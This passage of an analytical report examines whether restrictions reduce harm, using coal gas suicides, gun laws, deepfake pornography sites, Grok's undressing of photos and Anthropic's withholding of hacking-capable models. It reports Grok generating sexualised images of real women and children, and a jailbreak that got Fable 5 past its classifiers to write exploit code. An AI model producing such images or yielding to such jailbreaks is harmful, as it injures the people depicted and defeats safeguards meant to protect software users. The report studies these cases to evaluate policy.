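If the whole increase in suicides by other methods came from people who would have used gas, those methods replaced 14% of the gas suicides. The true figure could be lower, because suicide was rising in most of Europe at the time and other methods might have become more common in Britain anyway. It could be higher if something else, such as better emergency care, was reducing suicide. Even so, if nearly everyone had switched methods, it would be hard to explain why total suicides fell by a third as gas suicides disappeared.

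The evidence on American gun laws is less clear. Murphy and Morral summarise a study by Ghiani, Hawkins and Baum (2019), which covered 2005 to 2015 and counted the gun laws in each state. As states added laws, firearm suicides fell, but suicides by other means rose among Black men and women, white women and older people. This suggests that some people in those groups switched methods. But like other studies that count laws, this one cannot show which laws led people to switch, or rule out that other differences between the states explain the results.

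A later study by Morral, Schell and Scherling (2024), also in Murphy and Morral's summary, used a scale of only seven laws and found lower overall suicide rates in states with stricter laws, among both veterans and non-veterans. The two results are compatible if only some people switch methods.

### Measuring the total

To test for substitution, researchers should measure the harm done with the restricted item, the same harm done by other means, and the total, and compare each with an estimate of what it would have been without the restriction.

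| Targeted harm | Same harm by other means | Total | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | Falls | Few people switched |
| Falls | Rises by less | Falls by less | Some people switched, or the substitute did less harm |
| Falls | Rises by as much | No change | The harm moved |
| Falls | Also falls | Falls | Something besides the restriction reduced harm |

Australia after 1996 resembles the last row, which is why Chapman and colleagues could not attribute the faster decline in gun deaths to the gun law. British coal gas resembles the second row. Dividing the increase in other methods by the fall in the targeted method estimates s × k in the formula for harm avoided, the share of blocked harm that comes back in another form. For coal gas, this share is about 0.14.

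The same test works in reverse when a government loosens a restriction. Parker, in *Guns in Public*, describes her July 2026 study of 11 states that began letting people carry concealed handguns without a permit between 2015 and 2019. She used monthly records from thousands of police agencies and compared these states with others that had not changed their rules. Over the following 12 months, her estimates were:

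| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Assaults with a firearm | About +12% |
| Assaults with other weapons | No significant change |
| All violent crime | About +7% |
| Burglary, theft and other property crime | No significant change |

Total assaults went up, so most of the gun assaults were probably additional. If people had only used guns in place of knives or fists, gun assaults would have gone up, other assaults would have gone down and the total would have stayed the same. Property crime provides a further check, because a general crime wave would probably increase it too.

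The middle result, no significant change in assaults with other weapons, does not by itself rule out complete substitution. Suppose a state has 1,000 assaults a year, 300 of them with guns. A 12% increase in gun assaults adds 36. If all 36 replaced assaults with other weapons, those would fall from 700 to 664, or by about 5%, and only a fairly precise study could detect a fall that small. The increase in total violent crime makes complete substitution unlikely.

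Gun assaults also started to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks that gun owners began carrying early, much as buyers rushed to get assault weapons in 1994, but the early rise could also mean that violence was increasing for another reason. Police made over 20% fewer arrests for weapons offences, partly because some of the conduct had become legal, and less enforcement may have contributed to the violence. The states were less urban and had less gun violence than average, so the same law could have a different effect in Texas or Florida, which adopted it later.

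### When people give up and when they switch

People are least likely to switch to another method when they act on impulse. A suicidal crisis can pass within hours, so a person who has to wait or look for another method may no longer want to die by then. Waiting periods for guns, which RAND's ratings link to fewer suicides, rely on this delay. Many fights are also unplanned, which may explain why more guns in public places led to more assaults in Parker's study.

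Even people who switch may cause less harm. Someone who punches a stranger in a bar is much less likely to kill him than someone who shoots him. A count of incidents could then show complete substitution even though deaths fell, so researchers need to measure the severity of incidents as well as their number.

Searching for a substitute can also be expensive. Koper and colleagues cite evidence that assault weapons sell on the street for three to six times the legal price in places with strict gun laws and few guns. Some buyers can't pay that much, and others don't know whom to ask. A higher price also gives legal owners a reason to sell to collectors instead of criminals.

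Substitution is likely to be nearly complete when the alternative does the same job, costs about the same and is easy to find, and when the person has time to look for it. The altered AR-15, which lacked a bayonet mount, met all of these conditions for both target shooters and people planning a murder.

The main reason to doubt that gun laws prevent mass shootings is that the killers plan them. In 2012 the criminologist James Alan Fox, whom NRA-ILA quotes, described mass killers as determined people who plan methodically and find the means regardless of the law. He may be right about most of them, but the gun a killer finds instead may be less deadly, and the case for magazine limits depends on that difference. A limit that forces him to reload more often may give some people time to escape.

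For many digital services, people may be able to find an equally good alternative with a quick search. Someone who finds one deepfake pornography site closed can reach another without paying street prices or driving to Arizona.

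## Closing a deepfake pornography site

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, usually a woman, who did not consent to it. Victims suffer distress, humiliation and harassment, and some withdraw from the internet. People make sexual deepfakes every day, unlike the AI misuses that developers fear most, and many appear on public websites where researchers can count them. Researchers therefore have a rare chance to test an AI restriction with the methods they use to study gun laws.

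### How people make and share sexual deepfakes

In 2017, making a deepfake usually meant swapping a celebrity's face onto a pornographic performer's body, with software that took some skill to use. Making one is now much easier. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude for a small fee, and some general chatbots do something similar. People with more skill run open-weight image generators themselves and add small files, called LoRAs, that adapt the generator to depict a particular person or act.

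*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the other technologies involved. Model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host generators and LoRAs. Users share the finished images on forums and image boards, and on some boards they post a photo of someone they know and ask a stranger to make the fake. Search engines, app stores and advertising bring in new users, and hosting and payment companies keep the businesses running. A restriction can apply at any of these points.

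### Two events in one week

MrDeepFakes was the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, a market for custom videos and a forum where members taught each other. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a report. A week later, MrDeepFakes shut down. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason.

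Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one intervention and measured activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the Adult Requests board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The researchers withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large pornography forum with a deepfake section. Website B is an image board where users label their own uploads, and the researchers tracked the labels "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

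For the counterfactual, the researchers built a synthetic control for each deepfake category from other kinds of pornography on the same site, matched on weekly activity before 28 April. They used placebo tests, as in the Connecticut study, to judge whether chance could explain the later differences between each category and its control.

| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Probability of a result this extreme by chance |
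|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 10% |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 3.7% |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 3.7% |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 2.0% |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1.8% |
| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 53.5% |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 16.7% |

The extra posts amount to about a third of the 4chan board's average weekly total over the study, roughly half of Website A's, and just over a tenth of the AI-generated posts on Website B.

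Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites without reducing it overall. They point out that MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. They also cite a study of two large sex advertising sites that closed in 2018, around the time Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertising had grown on offshore sites.

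### Migration or growth

The study did not follow anyone from one site to another, but the increases look too large for migration alone to explain. Over about seven years, MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors, or about 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. It also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors in the 23 weeks after the House vote, more than MrDeepFakes had ever had. That figure may count some people twice, because anyone who posts again after a two-month gap counts as newly active. Still, much of the increase probably came from people who had never posted on MrDeepFakes, though some of them may have watched videos there.

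Better AI tools could also explain the result. They would increase deepfakes without increasing other kinds of pornography, and the synthetic control estimate would include that growth in the effect of the Act and the closure. Comparing categories within a site accounts for changes that affect the whole site, such as a surge of visitors, but not for changes that affect only AI images.

The closure of a site in May also cannot have started the increase on Website A, because deepfake posts there began to pull ahead in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the Act or were reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March. When the researchers used that date as the start, the gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, so the increase is unlikely to be an artefact of the date they chose.

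4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the vote, so its activity during the baseline weeks was unusual. The researchers had nine comparison categories left after discarding poor matches, so the lowest p-value the test could give was 10%. They marked this result as significant although it misses the usual 5% threshold. The study of young people's suicides in Missouri had the same problem.

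On Website B, some users may just have changed how they labelled their posts. If all 65 of the missing "Celebrities" posts had been labelled "AI-generated" instead, they would account for more than 60% of the increase in "AI-generated" posts.

Together, the results are good evidence that posting on these three sites did not fall sharply, but much weaker evidence that the Act and the closure caused the increase.

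### What a count of posts leaves out

MrDeepFakes' video library and its audience disappeared when the site closed. Researchers would have to compare that loss with the gains elsewhere to find out whether total harm fell, but the study measured only the gains. It also counted posts rather than viewers or victims, so it can't show how many women were depicted or how many people watched. The closure may have reduced harm, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

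Many of the extra 4chan posts may not have led to an image. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts on the board and found that 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied the same board for 41 days in early 2026 and found a matching image for only 23% of requests. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that 62 of 17,702 image requests on another 4chan board succeeded. Medeiros and colleagues used software that analysed only text, while Cui and colleagues matched faces, so the rates are not comparable. Both studies probably missed some replies, but most requests seem to go unanswered.

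On the other hand, the average post may do more harm on 4chan than on MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the requests board. People who were not celebrities were the targets of 56% of these deepfakes and 75% of the requests. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. If the closure led even a few people to start targeting someone they knew, the posts on 4chan could do more harm than the MrDeepFakes posts they replaced.

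Neither 4chan study had access to the private chat groups that users invited each other to join. If a restriction pushed people into those groups, public posts would fall even if harm did not.

The period after the events was also short, and it ended before 19 May 2026, when the Act began requiring websites to remove reported images. The study therefore tested the threat of prosecution and the expectation of stricter rules, not the removal system. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on any of the three sites, which is less surprising because removal was not yet required. The 4chan board was still busy months later, averaging about 13,700 posts a week in Cui and colleagues' data, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier study.

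### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai restricted the tools for making deepfakes instead of the images. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, it banned content depicting real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) had already found nearly 35,000 models labelled "celebrity" on the site, most of them LoRAs, with close to 15 million downloads in total. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 targeted women.

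In August 2024, before its wider ban of 2025, Civitai prohibited requests for depictions of real people, but they continued. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests in which users offered payment on the site between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for depictions of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a LoRA made for an innocent-looking request can produce sexual images later. Ghosh and colleagues offer their figures as a baseline for later studies and did not measure the effects of the wider ban.

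*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users responded to that ban by saving the models and re-uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about one in seven of those Hawkins and his co-authors had counted. The uploads broke Hugging Face's rules, but some stayed there for nearly five months.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected from eight sites 23,947 models that openly advertised harmful uses. One of the sites archives models from the others. Civitai tightened several of its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day the archive received a large number of copies from Civitai. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

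This comparison could hardly have detected a successful ban, so it is weak evidence that the ban failed. Wang and colleagues counted every kind of harmful model, and most were for pornography in general or for copyrighted characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 (4%) depicted real people. At that share, a ban that worked perfectly would have removed about 18 of the 451.

Before the ban, Civitai alone had nearly 35,000 celebrity models. A year later, Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people on eight sites. Much of the gap must come from their methods, since they searched for words associated with harm and would have missed a model labelled only with an actress's name. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the ban had removed most of the openly advertised models.

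Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 that, since the ban, people had to make their own celebrity LoRAs and that he could not find two he wanted. Mentions of deepfake tools on that board rose briefly in July and August, perhaps because people were looking for replacements. But the data begin in June, after the ban, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison.

This evidence concerns the supply of models and doesn't show whether people made fewer deepfakes of celebrities. The ban could do little for people who are not famous, because newer tools can make a deepfake from an ordinary photo without a LoRA of the person.

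### The limits on Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Ding and colleagues cite a press report of more than 6,700 images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Cui and colleagues.

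That is about 270,000 images a day. Cui and colleagues found fewer than 600 a day on 4chan's requests board. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts "sexualised" images, which include pictures of women in bikinis, and the second covers explicit material. Still, the first is more than 450 times the second, which suggests that an easy tool on a popular site can add a large number of images.

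On 9 January 2026, X limited the Grok chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers. The Verge, a technology news outlet, reported the same day that people without a subscription could still make the images through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X.

The Verge's test shows that users could get around the limit, but not how many did. The estimate of 3 million images covers the period before the limit, so it does not measure the limit's effect. Measuring that would require counting images on X in the same way afterwards and checking whether use of nudify apps rose at the same time. A fall in Grok images could also come from bad publicity or from users losing interest, so the study would also need to compare Grok with a similar service that had not changed its rules.

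### What users can and cannot replace

Models are the easiest part of the supply chain to replace. Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 models for making sexual content that users had shared on the requests board, nearly all through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of them at least once, but they were still available to download. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that the archive still offered after Civitai had removed them. Open-weight models were also used to make more than half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos whose origin Cui and colleagues could estimate, so no company could have cut off the people using them.

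Users can replace a closed website fairly easily when similar ones already exist. Websites A and B each had more deepfake-related posts than MrDeepFakes before it closed. Website A apparently ignores removal requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Website B seems to comply with many such requests. A victim may therefore be worse off if a closure sends users to a site like Website A.

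Skilled makers are scarcer. On the requests board, 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of the deepfakes, and one of them posted 780. Requests jumped whenever that account opened a new thread. Medeiros and colleagues recommend disrupting the people who teach others. Of 71 named users who began posting deepfakes during their study, 40 had earlier interacted with someone who shared tools or advice. This doesn't show that the teaching mattered, because people who want to make deepfakes are more likely to seek out teachers. The figure also excludes anonymous users, who write more than 90% of the posts.

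Sites find it even harder to do without large companies. An audit that Ding and colleagues cite found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided services to 62 of 85 nudify websites, and that 53 let users sign in with Google. MrDeepFakes said it closed because it had lost a service provider, and payment companies helped bring about Civitai's ban. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store. But this kind of pressure has limits too, as Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after it lost card payments.

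Nudify apps also depend on users to advertise them. On Reddit, many people post referral links in return for free credits. When the most-mentioned app changed its terms in October 2025 to let it cancel those credits, mentions of it fell sharply, and many of the rest were complaints. Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign that action by a provider can work. However, they measured mentions, not use, and some users moved to other apps.

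Restricting an easy mainstream tool may prevent more harm than closing a specialist site. People who used MrDeepFakes had gone looking for it and could look for another site. Many of Grok's users were already on X and only needed to type a reply. Some of them would probably not have bothered to find another tool, much as most Israeli soldiers without a rifle at the weekend did not turn to another method of suicide. Those who did switch might also have done less harm, because Grok published its images immediately, while someone using an app still has to decide whether to share the result.

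The main reason for doubt is that nudify apps are also easy to use. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. Together, the apps had been downloaded 705 million times. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. If the rest are easy enough to find, Grok's users may have switched to them.

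Minnesota's ban on websites and apps that nudify images, passed in May 2026, could help to settle this. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covered the whole country at once, but few states have a law like Minnesota's. If schools and police in several states record victims' reports in the same way, researchers can compare the change in the number of reports in Minnesota with the change elsewhere. They would then be counting people harmed instead of posts.

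## Withholding AI models that can hack: Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic and then the US government tried to keep AI hacking ability away from attackers. Most of the evidence on whether they succeeded is indirect, consisting of flaws that defenders repaired and dates on which other models caught up. Break-ins at companies can be harder to count than sexual deepfakes on public websites, because the victim may keep a break-in quiet or fail to notice it.

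### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it began expanding the programme to about 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

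Anthropic withheld the model because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some careless ones, to have models with the same ability soon. Withholding the model would give defenders time to repair the flaws it had found before then.

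Suppose a water company's software has a flaw that an attacker with an equally good model would find in August. Withholding the model helps if the company repairs the flaw in July, but not if the repair arrives in September or if no attacker would ever have looked. The benefit depends on how long defenders' lead over attackers lasts and how much they repair in that time. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

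### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The update does not report how many of these flaws the partners had repaired. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

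Anthropic publishes fuller figures for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from the update and from a copy of Anthropic's disclosure dashboard posted by Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard also counts flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
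|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches. Still, patching flaws is now slower than finding them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not track installations.

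Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, almost five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws but Anthropic's more detailed ledger showed only 202.

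Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's model overrated the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Most of the flaws seem to be real, since the outside security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November. The share can be much lower for individual projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings, and only one was a genuine security flaw.

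### How long the lead lasted

Time-to-match is the time between the start of a restriction and the day when people outside it can get an equally capable tool. After that day, the people whom Anthropic shut out have a substitute about as good as the original, so k in the formula for harm avoided is close to 1. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a match:

| Date (2026) | Days after 7 April | Event |
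|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | A UK government test rates OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards |
| 2 September | 148 | In another test, no rival matches Mythos unaided, but one does with added software |

The earliest evidence of another model matching Mythos comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a long attack on a simulated company, though the network had no active defences. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale.

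Anthropic then improved its model. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version of Mythos completed *The Last Ones*, the 32-step range, in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had each completed it in three of ten. This gap isn't good evidence of a difference in ability, because with so few attempts, two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had ever solved.

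The September test gives the longest lead. The consulting firm Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models try to break into a defended network without supporting software. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos could take control of the network without starting with a stolen password. Booz Allen then gave the model ranked 15th an attack harness, a program that organises a model's work and runs tools for it, and that model matched the leader. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) had made a similar point in May about a smaller, cheaper model that needed more help from its user. An attacker who can write or download a harness has no reason to work without one, so testing models on their own probably overstates the lead.

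An open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview matters more than a closed one that does, because no company can withdraw an open-weight model after release. The evidence here covers only parts of an attack. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a sceptical review, describes a test in which two open-weight models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75. Two of the findings matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. Finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it, and easier still for a tester who knows roughly where to look. The test therefore does not show when an open-weight model could do everything Mythos Preview could do in April.

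AISI's longer records suggest that any such lead will be short. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can finish had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a developer one doubling behind would reach the leader's present level in less than five months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both ahead of the trend.

Reasonable estimates of Anthropic's lead over public models range from three weeks to five months. If the lead lasted three weeks, nearly all the open-source repairs came too late, since maintainers had patched only 97 flaws by 22 May. They had patched about 420 by the end of a five-month lead. Partners such as Mozilla, which repair their own code, surely fixed many more in the same time, so most of any benefit from the lead probably went to users of those partners' products.

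### What would have happened anyway

Under Glasswing, Anthropic gave a strong model to defenders and withheld it from everyone else. The repair counts show what defenders did with the model. Defenders would have found much the same flaws if Anthropic had released it to the public on the same day, but attackers would have had it too. The harm avoided by withholding the model is the harm those attackers would have done in the weeks before they found a substitute, which the repair counts don't measure.

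The repair count overstates even how much the model helped defenders, because other people would have found some of the flaws without it. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. That is about one in 11 when compared with the ledger's 202 fixes, and other people would have found more of the flaws later.

Defenders also had other models. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. In its first three weeks, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over three times the number of open-source patches that Anthropic had recorded by November. Anthropic says this is because companies can fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer. If so, more money for open-source maintainers might have prevented more harm than giving defenders a longer lead.

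Anthropic's ledger could help researchers estimate how many of the listed flaws attackers would have found on their own. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details once they are published. Researchers could take all the flaws in the ledger on a given day and count how many of them other people report, or attackers exploit, over the next six months. A six-month head start on those flaws would be worth little if outsiders independently found 2% of them, and a lot if they found 40%. This would require reliable dates, but Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk.

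The theory also requires that only the people Anthropic chose use the model. Neither the May update nor the dashboard gives figures on unauthorised use. Such figures would matter more as the programme grew from 50 partners to 200, because each partner has its own staff and its own passwords to protect.

Withholding the model also disadvantaged some defenders. A hospital or small software company outside Glasswing had to protect itself with weaker public models, while the partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Those outsiders got part of the benefit through patches to software they used. But no partner would have scanned a hospital's own badly configured network, because it isn't part of anyone's product. Anthropic later widened access, and in October it opened applications from security professionals under a three-level scheme.

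### The 18 days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release.

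Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, Anthropic accepted a lower Targetedness Ratio to catch more misuse.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order was an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreigners, and that it covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

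The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The other partners, including foreign ones, waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic still had to agree on their access with the government.

### The government's case and the reply

According to Anthropic, the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with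 American interests. In his letter ending the controls, quoted by 9to5Mac, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

The order is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to known harm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards would have given the public what Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Officials learned of a partial jailbreak three days after the release and could not be sure how much more it could unlock. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

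On 14 June, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports their argument that other models, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could find insecure code just as well. The signatories concluded that the order took the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced.

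Anthropic's tests support the point about substitutes. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so for this task attackers already had a substitute that no government order could remove. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests fairly easily.

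These tests do not fully answer the precautionary case, because they show only what the reported jailbreak did, not whether someone could have extended it. The best evidence on that is the pre-release testing, in which Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. This makes a complete failure in the following weeks unlikely, but testers working for a few weeks could have missed a jailbreak that one of millions of users might find.

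The letter's two claims are also in tension. If other models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them as easily as attackers, and the order would have done them little harm. The order could have hurt defenders more than attackers if Fable 5 helped mainly with defence. But Fable 5's classifiers blocked much of the work that defenders and attackers share, including searches for security flaws. The defenders with the most to lose were probably the few partners who had Mythos 5.

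Even their loss may have been modest. Human review was already the slowest part of Glasswing, and in May thousands of possible flaws were awaiting review. Reviewers could check these without the model, so losing it for 18 days may not have delayed many open-source repairs. Partners who relied on Mythos 5 to scan new code or watch for intruders would have been affected sooner. William Wright, head of the security company Closed Door Security, who did not sign the letter, expected the sudden cut-off to cause huge logistical problems for such organisations.

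Some of the disruption to legitimate users continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If attackers could already get the same help from other models, the classifier disrupts legitimate work while preventing almost no harm. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", meaning how far they take a user beyond other available tools. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on that measure.

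### How many attacks a study would need

Anthropic's account of the suspension contains no figures for attacks during the 18 days. The period was probably too short for such figures to show whether the suspension reduced harm.

Suppose a researcher compares the number of attacks in two periods of equal length, one with the restriction and one without. N is the number expected without it, and d is the share by which the restriction reduces attacks. The expected gap between the two counts is then d × N. If attacks happen independently, chance makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of √((2 − d) × N). For the study to find a significant result at the 5% level 80% of the time, the expected gap has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, 1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 to clear it that often. Solving for N gives:

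N = 7.84 × (2 − d) ÷ d²

| Fall in attacks | Attacks expected without the restriction | Attacks per day, if the period is 18 days | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 2.6 | 950 |
| 30% | 148 | 8.2 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 83 | 30,000 |

Suppose a public database records one serious AI-assisted attack a week, a rate chosen only for illustration. It would record an average of 2.6 attacks in 18 days. Even if the suspension had stopped every attack, the result would not have been statistically significant, because a count of zero would occur by chance 8% of the time. With one attack a day, a study would still fail to detect a halving of attacks more than half the time.

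A longer baseline would help a little. If researchers knew the normal rate exactly, they would need 26 expected attacks instead of 47 to detect a halving. But attacks also come in campaigns, and when a gang uses one flaw against 20 companies, the result is closer to one independent event than to 20. If this clustering triples the variance of the counts, every figure in the table triples.

The suspension was a poor experiment for other reasons too. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so attackers had hardly begun to use it and there was no normal period to use as a baseline. Comparing the suspension with the weeks after it would not isolate the order's effect either, because Fable 5 came back with a different classifier. Every customer lost access on the same day, so there was also no comparison group.

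Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview lasted longer, but studying its effect presents the same difficulty. In the nine weeks before Fable 5's release, a study could detect a halving of serious AI-assisted attacks only if the baseline rate were at least about 270 a year. It would also have to estimate how many attacks would have occurred if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview.

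### Why totals of cyberattacks mislead

Researchers could get a larger sample by counting all cyberattacks, but the restriction would affect only a small share of them. If attackers use AI in a way that matters in 5% of attacks, and a restriction halves those, total attacks fall by 2.5%. A study would need almost 25,000 attacks in each period to detect that change. Koper and colleagues had the same problem with assault weapons, which accounted for only about 2% of gun crime.

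AI-assisted attacks are hard to identify. A victim's records may show which commands an intruder ran but not whether a person or a model wrote them. The model's developer may know, if it recognised the misuse. But when an attacker runs an open-weight model, no company has a record of that misuse, so developers' reports would miss attackers who had switched to one.

Many victims also don't report attacks, and the share who detect them changes. Better defensive tools can make recorded attacks rise while real attacks fall:

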